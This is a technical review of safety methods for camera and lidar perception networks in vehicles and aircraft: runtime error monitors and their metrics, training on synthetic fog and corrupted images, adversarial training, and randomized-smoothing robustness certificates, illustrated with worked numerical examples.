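At temperature *T* = 1, softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 for pedestrian, cyclist and car into shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The monitor rejects the output if the largest share is below its threshold. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 lowers the largest share to 0.63 but leaves "pedestrian" in first place, so it can bring confidence closer to actual accuracy without correcting any label. Ferreira and colleagues warn that softmax only normalises the logits and often gives high confidence to wrong answers.

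The **energy** score keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same softmax shares as 4, 2 and 1, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is 14.2 for the first set and 4.2 for the second. A monitor rejects inputs with low scores because unfamiliar objects are expected to produce lower logits.

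**Distance to training features** uses the list of numbers, or feature vector, that the network computes just before its output. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers calculate the mean feature vector *μ* of each class *c* in the training data and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the features vary. The score for an image *x* with features *e*(*x*) is its squared distance from the closest class:

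$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The matrix gives less weight to features that vary a lot. If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first and 0.25 for the second. A nearest-neighbour monitor assumes nothing about the shape of each class. It stores the feature vectors of the training inputs and measures the distance from a new input's feature vector to, say, the fifth closest stored one.

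**Reconstruction error** needs a second network, an autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild the training images. It usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between an image and its copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But the autoencoder and the detector may generalise differently, so an image that is difficult for one can be easy for the other.

Measuring **disagreement** requires several answers to the same image. In an ensemble, they come from separately trained networks, as in Patel and Jung's lidar study. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time. Suppose four networks all give a 50 per cent chance of "pedestrian" and 50 per cent of "cyclist". The image is ambiguous to all four, and none of the total uncertainty of 1 bit comes from disagreement. If two networks instead give 99 per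 cent for "pedestrian" and two give 99 per cent for "cyclist", the average is still 50 per cent and the total is still 1 bit, but disagreement accounts for 0.92 bits of it. The extra runs take time, which may rule the method out for a car that processes 30 images a second.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Most of these scores come from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong goal for a safety monitor. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so they propose judging monitors by whether they reject the inputs the network gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope".

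They tested how much the difference matters by running each of two image classifiers on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. These images showed new kinds of objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or had been manipulated to fool the classifier. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. Even with new kinds of objects, where every answer is wrong, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered and manipulated images.

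That 7 per cent depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. One of their classifiers is right on 93.7 per cent of familiar images. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 showing new objects, it makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the others. A perfect novelty detector would miss only the 630, or 6 per cent of all errors. If 1 image in 100 showed a new object, which may be closer to ordinary operation, the same detector would miss 86 per cent of all errors.

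A perfect novelty detector can also reject too many inputs. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened the familiar images, the classifier still labelled 80 per cent of them correctly. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the methods used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not to the goal. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from either. If some feature of the dog resembles a truck, the network may confidently report a truck, and its internal features may look ordinary too. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to try to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.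 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

Larger networks and more training data improved results only slowly. To find the limit for any method based on features, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real monitor would not have both. Even with features from the largest model they tested, its AUROC on difficult images was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Ensembles have a different problem, because their networks' predictions agree more as the training data grows, although the world still contains objects that none of the networks has learned.

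Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images. In the experiment, this improved the detection of most new kinds of objects but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. That loss could outweigh the gain for a car, which should still recognise a pedestrian in fog.

Softmax confidence is often low for a familiar photograph that shows several kinds of object, because more than one label fits. Li and colleagues count rejecting such a photograph as a mistake because the image is not new, while Guérin's group counts it as a mistake only if the classifier's answer was right. Softmax confidence is therefore a poor measure of novelty but may be more useful for predicting errors.

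Detecting novelty is still useful because developers have no test results for conditions that their data leaves out, so they cannot justify relying on the perception model there even if it happens to be right. Ferreira and colleagues take a middle position and would judge a monitor by the errors it catches, but test it on every kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

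Guérin and several others from this group later combined the approaches in a system that finds the runway during landing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placed three monitors in series around a small YOLOv5 detector:

- **Operating conditions:** the first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of the operational design domain. For example, the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, and the aircraft may roll by at most 10 degrees.
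- **Familiarity:** the second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training data.
- **Model scope:** the third compares values from the detector's last internal layer with the ranges they had for correct detections in training.

The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one, and required an IoU of 0.7 for a correct box. The table scales their results to 1,000 images. The last column gives the average number of wrong images that would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

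| Monitors | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images passed | Correct images rejected | Wrong images caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Familiarity | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| Operating conditions and model scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 56 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

With all three monitors, the share of images that the model gets wrong and the monitors let through falls from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent. Most of this drop comes from how many images the monitors reject, which is 41 per cent of the total. They caught 97 errors, and rejecting as many images at random would have caught about 82. Among the images that pass, the error rate is 17.7 per cent, only slightly below the original 20.2 per cent.

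The model-scope monitor alone catches about twice as many errors as chance, while the other two do little better than chance. The detector was wrong on 22 per cent of images outside the permitted approach and 20 per cent of those inside, so the limits hardly separate difficult images from easy ones. The limits may still be worth enforcing, because the safety argument covers only flights within them. The monitor that checks them also had no weather data, although the specified domain requires clear daylight.

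In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and excess brightness to the images. The familiarity monitor caught almost all the errors under many of these conditions, often by rejecting nearly every image. With mild noise, it rejected 99.8 per cent of images, although the detector was right on 68 per cent. But with a medium "frosted glass" blur, the detector was wrong on 39 per cent of images and the monitor caught only one error in six.

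The model-scope monitor performed worst when the detector made the most errors. Under heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor caught about one in 17 of those errors. The researchers' explanation is that whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the values the monitor relies on. They therefore recommend removing clearly abnormal images first, but conclude that all these monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

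### Predicting missed people

Developers can also train a monitor directly on a detector's misses. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) did this for YOLOv8 and the class "person". The monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a foundation model (a large model that can serve many tasks) trained on unlabeled images.

For each image, the monitor works as follows:

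1. It takes YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, which correspond to small, medium and large objects. DINO separately summarises the image in 768 numbers.
2. Trainable layers merge the three scales and relate them to DINO's summary. Two small networks then reduce the merged features and DINO's summary to 64 numbers each. Call these two lists *a* and *b*.
3. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and the monitor rejects the image if the score is below 0.843.

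The training labels came from comparing YOLOv8's output with the true boxes. An image was "safe" if every person had a matching box whose confidence and IoU were both at least 0.5. One unmatched person made it "unsafe", however many people the image showed. The trainable layers learned to produce a small angle for safe images and a large one for unsafe images, while YOLOv8 and DINO stayed unchanged.

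The researchers trained the monitor and set its threshold on 64,115 COCO images that show people. YOLOv8 had been trained on the same images, and a detector usually misses fewer people in its training images than in new ones, so the monitor may have had too few misses to learn from.

They argue that the design tends to be cautious. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so meaningless features would trigger an alarm. But an unfamiliar image can produce ordinary-looking features instead of random ones, as Li's car and truck example illustrates.

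YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the 10,777 people in 2,693 other COCO images. In the images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people. The entire increase comes from leaving images out, because the monitor does not add or correct boxes.

The researchers set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5 per cent, meaning that the monitor rejects about 1 in 20 safe images. This rate does not limit how many unsafe images the monitor rejects, and the paper does not give the total number of rejections.

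The published figures imply a lower bound on the number of people in rejected images. YOLOv8 missed about 3,850 people in the full test. If recall among accepted images was 84.5 per cent, those images can contain at most about 1,270 missed people, even if they include every person the detector found. The rejected images must therefore contain at least 2,580 missed people, or 24 per cent of everyone in the test. The share is higher if the detector also found people in rejected images.

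A monitor can achieve such a result by rejecting crowded scenes, without any sophisticated comparison of features. Suppose 90 images show one person each and the detector finds 81 of them, while 10 images show 20 people each and it finds half the people in each image. Overall recall is 62 per cent. A rule that rejects every crowd raises recall to 90 per cent and never rejects a safe image, because the detector misses someone in every crowd. However, the rejected images contain 69 per cent of the people. These rejections are correct by the monitor's definition, but a car that used this rule would lose its camera detector in the places with the most pedestrians. To rule out this explanation for KGFP's improvement, the researchers would have to compare accepted and rejected images with similar numbers of people.

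KGFP did much better than the novelty scores on ordinary photographs. The next table compares recall among accepted images, including images from COCO-O, a collection of drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unusual pictures. The original ViM combines features with logits, but the version here measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions common in training.

| Monitor | COCO photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Sketches | Average of six shifted sets |
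|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| Classifiers using DINO features only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |

The novelty scores were at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted them only to safe images, while KGFP also learned from unsafe ones. A fairer comparison is with a version of KGFP that has the same labels and both sets of features but uses an ordinary classifier instead of the angle. It reached 83.7 per cent, so the angle contributed less than one percentage point. The classifiers that had the labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to require both the detector's own features and examples of its misses.

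On the shifted images, KGFP's lead over nearest neighbours shrinks to 1.4 percentage points, and both novelty scores do better than KGFP on sketches. The researchers kept the threshold they had set on ordinary photographs, as a car in unfamiliar conditions would have to, so the 5 per cent limit may not hold on the shifted images. YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85 per cent for both ordinary and new kinds of images, but its results for the new kinds contradict this.

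### Monitors on driving data

Two other monitors from 2026 predict misses on road scenes. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) takes the average features from four layers of a camera detector, and a small network learns how much weight to give each layer. Unlike Zimmermann's group, Keser and Knoll trained the monitor on images that the detector had not learned from. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a lidar detector by recording five statistics for each internal channel, such as the mean and the maximum. A network uses these statistics from four successive frames, half a second apart, to predict whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

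The table compares the strongest results with those of the other two studies. A dash marks a figure missing from the study. The first two rows for TRIM describe the same monitor at different thresholds.

| Monitor | Detector and data | AUROC | Images with errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFA | DETR, KITTI | 0.91 | 79% | – |
| LFA | DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 87% | – |
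| LFA | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.72 | 97% | – |
| TRIM | CenterPoint, nuScenes | 0.70 | 95% | 76% |
| TRIM | CenterPoint, nuScenes | 0.70 | 50% | 24% |
| TRIM, single frame | CenterPoint, nuScenes | 0.69 | 95% | 82% |
| KGFP | YOLOv8, COCO | 0.93 | – | 5% |
| All three runway monitors | YOLOv5, synthetic landings | – | 48% | 39% |

The studies define errors differently, so the rows cannot be used to rank the monitors. TRIM ignores objects outside its corridor, whereas LFA counts a missed car anywhere in the image. Some apparent false alarms may be correct. Keser and Knoll show images in which the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that were missing from the human labels.

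Using several frames improved TRIM slightly. The detector's own confidence predicted misses slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high confidence score. The maximum confidence in a frame can therefore be high even when the detector misses a pedestrian half hidden among the other objects.

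### Which metrics bear on safety

AUROC averages a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds, but a car uses only one. On KITTI with the DETR detector, LFA had the best AUROC at 0.91, while a simpler monitor that used only the last layer scored 0.89. At the thresholds used, LFA missed 21 per cent of the images with errors and the simpler monitor missed 6 per cent. An engineer could lower LFA's threshold to catch more, but would then need to know how many error-free images it rejects. Similarly, KGFP's AUROC on shifted images was 0.80, compared with 0.69 for nearest neighbours, but the improvement in recall was only 1.4 percentage points.

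AUROC has a more basic flaw in the benchmarks for unfamiliar objects, where it does not count the objects that the detector misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the usual test, in which a detector runs on images of objects it has not learned and the monitor has to reject the resulting boxes. In one part of the benchmark, the detector drew no box on 59 per cent of the images, so the published AUROC described only the other 41 per cent.

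The researchers removed familiar objects that had mistakenly been included in the test and counted how many labelled unknown objects the systems found. On average, the systems correctly identified about 14 per cent of the objects that resembled the training classes. For the least similar objects, they identified about 3 per cent with output-based scores and 9 per cent with feature-based scores. AUROC differed little between these groups. Correctly rejecting a false "car" box is of little help to a vehicle if the system fails to report a camel in the road, as in one of the examples from Montoya and colleagues.

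The runway study uses measures closer to what a safety engineer needs. *Safety gain* is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, *residual hazard* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and *availability cost* is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. For the three runway monitors, safety gain is 9.7 per cent, residual hazard is 10.5 per cent and availability cost is 31.1 per cent. Diagnostic coverage is therefore 9.7 / (9.7 + 10.5), or 48 per cent. A vehicle project would also have to weight the errors by their consequences, because a missed pedestrian in the lane matters more than a missed parked car.

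### Nuisance alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. In TRIM's test, 15.25 per cent of frames contained a miss. At the threshold that catches 95 per cent of them, 1,000 frames produce these alarms:

- **Real:** about 152 frames contain a miss, and the monitor flags 145 of them.
- **False:** about 848 frames contain no miss, and the monitor flags 643 of them.

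The monitor raises an alarm on 79 per cent of frames, and 18 per cent of those frames contain a miss. The rate across all frames is 15 per cent, so an alarm gives the planner very little information. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as additional evidence for a larger system, not as a standalone alarm.

A much better hypothetical monitor might catch 95 per cent of dangerous errors and reject only 1 per cent of correct images. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error in 1 image out of 10,000 and the camera delivers 30 images a second. Of the 108,000 images delivered each hour, about 11 would contain a dangerous error. The monitor would catch about 10 of these and raise about 1,080 false alarms, an average of one every 3.3 seconds. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could reject only about 1 correct image in 108,000.

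Neighbouring images resemble each other, so false alarms would come in clusters, and there would be fewer separate interruptions than false alarms. The system could also wait to react until the monitor has flagged five images in a row, which would suppress isolated false alarms but delay every reaction. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 2 metres in the 0.13 seconds between the first image and the fifth. A slower vehicle response or a driver who needs several seconds to take over would add far more delay.

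A monitor that predicted misses in advance could make up for such delays. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM to predict a miss 1.5 seconds ahead, the time a car takes to travel 21 metres at 50 km/h. Its AUROC was 0.687, almost the same as the 0.692 for an equivalent version that detects misses in the current frame. But many misses last for several frames, so the monitor may be detecting one that has already begun. To measure the actual warning time, the researchers would have to count only the moments when a new miss starts, which they plan to do next.

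## Experiments on training data and robust training

Monitors don't fix a detector's weaknesses, but developers can try to remove them before release by training on more varied, corrupted or deliberately manipulated images, or by penalising dangerous misses more heavily. Such training often works on the disturbances developers simulate, but in a large 2026 experiment with simulated fog, the gains disappeared on photographs of real fog.

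### Lists of what can go wrong

Published lists of deep learning's weaknesses can help engineers choose training measures. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) presents a list drawn up at Bosch that pairs nine "safety concerns" with ten remedies. One concern is brittleness, meaning that a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output. The remedies for it include targeted tests and defences against manipulated images.

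Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen concerns after discussions with safety experts and engineers. They kept six unchanged, split the concern about unrepresentative data into four, extended two others and added two. The table lists their four groups of concerns and the measures that the two Bosch papers and others propose for use before release.

| Group | Concerns | Measures before release |
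|---|---|---|
| Open world | Domain too complex to specify, gaps in coverage, changes over time | More varied data, though not for changes that come later |
| Data preparation | Overlap between training and test data, poor labels, bias, mismatch with the real sensors or region | Separate recording days and places, labelling rules, rebalancing |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of training choices, unreliable uncertainty, brittleness, incomprehensibility | Weighted losses, calibration, corrupted or manipulated training images |
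| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intention and result, metrics that ignore safety, unknown behaviour in rare cases | Safety-related metrics and targeted tests, which find weaknesses but do not remove them |

Other papers divide the problem differently. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe et al., 2020) lists four weaknesses: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) lists five. One is inefficiency, which matters because a slow network leaves less computing power for redundancy.

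The Bosch lists are based on engineers' judgement rather than a count of errors on the road, so they don't show how much risk each concern accounts for. They also don't show how well the remedies work. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a concern has been mitigated enough, and Sämann and colleagues leave the link between particular remedies and weaknesses to future work.

### Gaps in the training data

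A training set can include every condition and still lack important combinations. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and three degrees of occlusion make 36 combinations. Twelve well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair, such as rain with dusk or dusk with a half-hidden pedestrian. The other 24 may still be missing, and one of them could be a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk in the rain. Ten more factors with three values each would raise the total to about 2.1 million, so developers usually aim to cover pairs or triples.

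Willers and colleagues recommend that developers first list the factors that matter in the operational design domain, including camera-mounting tolerances, and check how often each variation occurs in the data. The second step is to search the images themselves for gaps that the list does not cover, for example with an autoencoder that places similar images close together.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how much a large gap between training and test conditions can reduce accuracy. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another data set, ACDC. The table shows scores out of 100 for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather.

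| Test images | People found | Score for people | Score for cars | Average score for people, cars, buses and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 55% | 63.9 | 83.1 | 68.2 |
| Fog | 45% | 57.3 | 82.6 | 68.8 |
| Rain | 42% | 48.8 | 78.4 | 51.7 |
| Snow | 47% | 57.5 | 83.5 | 51.6 |
| Night | 36% | 41.8 | 65.2 | 31.7 |

In fog, the average score rose slightly even though the detector found fewer people. The average gives each class equal weight, so a better result on just 23 buses made up for the loss. At night, the average fell by more than half, but the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For people and cars alone, the average fell by about 27 per cent.

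These misses did not show up in the detector's confidence scores. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 2.1 percentage points on clear days and 1.4 at night. Calibration covers only the boxes the detector draws, so it can stay good while more people go undetected.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the drop to weather and light, but the two data sets may also differ in cameras, streets and labelling. A test on clear-weather ACDC images would have separated the effect of weather and light from these other differences. The study also doesn't test whether adding bad-weather images to the training data would close the gap.

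### Simulated fog and real fog

Real images of bad weather are scarce. Taylor and colleagues point out that one well-known test set, Foggy Driving, has only 101 images. Many developers therefore add fog to clear images with a physical model:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

*J* is a pixel's brightness in the clear image, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and *d* is the distance to the object. *t*, the share of light that gets through the fog, falls with distance, and *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 150 metres, 71 per cent of the light from a pedestrian gets through at 17 metres and 37 per cent at 50 metres. If the pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the fog 0.8, the coat appears at 0.37 at 17 metres and 0.58 at 50 metres.

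Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used this model on 270,000 clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset. They trained one set of detectors on the clear images, another on versions with a visibility of 150 metres, and a third on versions with visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They repeated each training run three times. The real test images were 1,140 foggy photographs from a data set called Seeing Through Fog. These are the results for the detector Faster R-CNN, again out of 100 but with a stricter score than in the previous table:

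| Training images | Clear test | Simulated fog, mixed | People only, clear test | People only, simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 24.9 | 34.9 | 25.4 | 6.5 |
| Fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 32.3 | 6.3 |
| Fog, 50–300 m | 30.8 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 5.9 |

Training on fog of varying density raised the score in simulated fog by 6.3 points and lowered it on clear images by 2.7. In real fog, detectors trained this way did slightly worse than those trained on clear images. Adding clear images to the training data might recover part of the loss on clear images, because the fog-trained detectors were trained on no clear Waymo images. The study did not test such a mixture.

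The very low scores in real fog suggest that fog was only part of the problem. A detector trained on about 800 of the real foggy photographs scored 25.5 on those held back for testing. The training and test photographs came from the same data set, so the detector may have benefited from familiar cameras and streets as well as from real fog.

Mohamed and Huang then trained on simulated fog first and real photographs second. With the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, this lowered the score to between 24.5 and 24.9. With a rate ten times higher, the score rose to between 25.7 and 26.1. Using an older set of simulated fog images, Multifog KITTI, raised it to 26.7, which is 1.2 points higher than training on real photographs alone.

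Even that small gain is uncertain. The researchers compared the learning rates on the test images, which tends to overstate the best rate's performance, and they report the result for real photographs alone at only one rate. They also did not try starting from the clear Waymo images, so the improvement may come from the extra street scenes rather than the fog.

Fog that looks more realistic to people is not necessarily better for training. In 440 comparisons, 22 people preferred the new fog images to those in Multifog KITTI 93 per cent of the time, but detectors trained on either kind performed about equally well. Willers and colleagues had warned that synthetic images can look realistic to people and still differ from real ones at the pixel level.

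Variety was useful within the simulation, where a mixed-fog training set three quarters the size of the full uniform-fog set gave about the same accuracy. Training on ten times as many images raised Faster R-CNN's scores by roughly a quarter.

Generative image editors can also produce rain, snow and darkness. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports that, in a test on real driving data, such images raised the score for pedestrians at night and in rain by 7 points out of 100, although the overall improvement was modest. However, the editor invented or distorted content, and the researchers kept only 2,981 of the 4,247 images converted to fog.

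Another option is to remove the fog or rain from an image before detection. According to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), earlier comparisons found that training on bad-weather images generally works better.

### Training on corrupted images

Developers cannot simulate every disturbance, so some train on random distortions in the hope that the network will also tolerate others. *AugMix*, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, does this as follows:

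1. It makes three altered copies of a training image, each with one to three random operations, such as a small rotation or a reduction in the number of colours.
2. It blends the copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original so that the image stays recognisable.
3. It repeats this to get a second altered version, and the network classifies the original and both versions.
4. The training loss penalises a wrong answer on the original and any disagreement among the three answers.

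The penalty for disagreement is called a consistency loss. If the three lists of class probabilities are *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average is *m*, the total loss is

$$L = -\ln p_0(y) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m)$$

where *y* is the correct class and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on the first version and 0.3 on the second, with the rest going to one other class. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the disagreement is 0.19. With *λ* = 12, the value in the original method, the disagreement adds 2.29, so this training step mostly pushes the network to treat the three images alike. If all three answers are equally wrong, the disagreement is zero, and only the ordinary loss corrects the network.

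AugMix's original results are now mainly of historical interest. On small photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, it reduced one network's error rate from about 27 to 11 per cent. The network had not trained on those corruptions, so it had learned something more general than how to handle a fixed set of distortions. But the test corruptions were also computer-generated, and the fog experiment shows why success on simulated conditions is not enough.

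The method also needs changes before it can train a detector. Blending several shifted or rotated copies of a street image puts the same pedestrian in several places, so no single bounding box is correct. Developers can limit the operations to colour and brightness, but this makes the training images less varied.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* replaces random distortions with the most harmful ones that an algorithm can find. The attacker may change an image *x* by a disturbance *δ* no larger than a budget *ε*, and training searches for network weights *θ* that keep the loss low even then:

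$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

In practice, projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. After several steps, the network trains on the resulting image. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

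In the classic experiment, Madry and colleagues (2018) used small photographs and let the attack change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 4 to 46 per cent but lowered it on unaltered images from 95 to 87 per cent. A car using such a model would be less accurate on ordinary images all the time, while the benefit would depend on how often it encountered anything resembling the attack.

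Willers and colleagues consider attacks on individual pixels unlikely in road traffic, because the attacker would need access to the car's image memory. A sticker on a sign is a more realistic threat, and developers can train against stickers in the same way. Several other defences seemed effective at first but failed against stronger attacks. In 2020, Willers and colleagues listed PGD training as one of only two approaches that researchers broadly accepted as effective to some degree.

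Adversarial training can even make a network perform worse in bad weather. Abrecht and colleagues note that it may reduce robustness to some corruptions, citing a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues. In that study, accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast fell from 86 per cent with ordinary training to 55 per cent with adversarial training. Fog also reduces contrast, so developers cannot assume that adversarial training will help a detector cope with it.

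Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a further obstacle for detectors in *Detection as Regression*: extending adversarial training to them directly takes a great deal of computation. They knew of only one earlier paper on defending detectors.

### A margin for the input

Instead of asking whether a network survives a particular attack, engineers can require it to tolerate any disturbance up to a certain size. This is a margin requirement on the input, in the same way that an enlarged box provides a margin on the output. For an input *x*, the margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the output:

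$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}$$

For every relevant image, *r*(*x*) must be at least some minimum. The size ‖*δ*‖ is often the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 1 corresponds to changing one value by the full range, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each.

If an attack with a norm of 0.8 succeeds, the margin is at most 0.8. A failed attack does not establish a minimum margin, because a better attack may succeed. To show that the margin is large enough, engineers need a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on *r*(*x*).

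The margin requirement makes sense only together with a limit on errors, because an output can have a large margin and still be wrong. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian has an unlimited margin.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how to calculate such a certificate for any classifier, however large. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise of standard deviation *σ* on every pixel value, and outputs the most frequent answer. Let *p*_A be the probability of that answer and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. No disturbance with an L2 norm below *R* can change the result of the vote:

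$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

The proof works because a disturbance shifts the cloud of noisy images without changing its shape, so after a small disturbance the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a disturbance of norm ‖*δ*‖ reduces the original answer's share of the votes from *p*_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*). In the example, a disturbance of norm 0.5 leaves the original answer with at least 91 per cent of the votes. At a norm of 1.16, that share can fall to 50 per cent, and the majority may change.

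The noise is much stronger than the disturbances it protects against, and it costs accuracy. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Noise *σ* | Correct without a disturbance | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at a radius of 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3 |

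The vote also takes time, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as the method's main weakness. Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that *p*_A is at least 0.99, the network must give the same answer for 688 noisy copies of the image. At 30 images a second, it would have to run more than 20,000 times a second. Developers can calculate certificates for test images in advance, but the car still has to hold a smaller vote on every image, because the guarantee applies only to the result of the vote.

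### What a radius means for a detector in fog

A detector outputs box coordinates as well as classes. Because averages of coordinates are sensitive to outliers, Chiang and colleagues take the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies. If the disturbance's norm is at most *σ*, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original values. Suppose these limits allow each edge of a correct 40 by 100 pixel box to move by at most 2 pixels. The lowest possible IoU is then 0.86, and the enlargement theorem guarantees that enlarging the box by a factor of 1.31 will cover the pedestrian.

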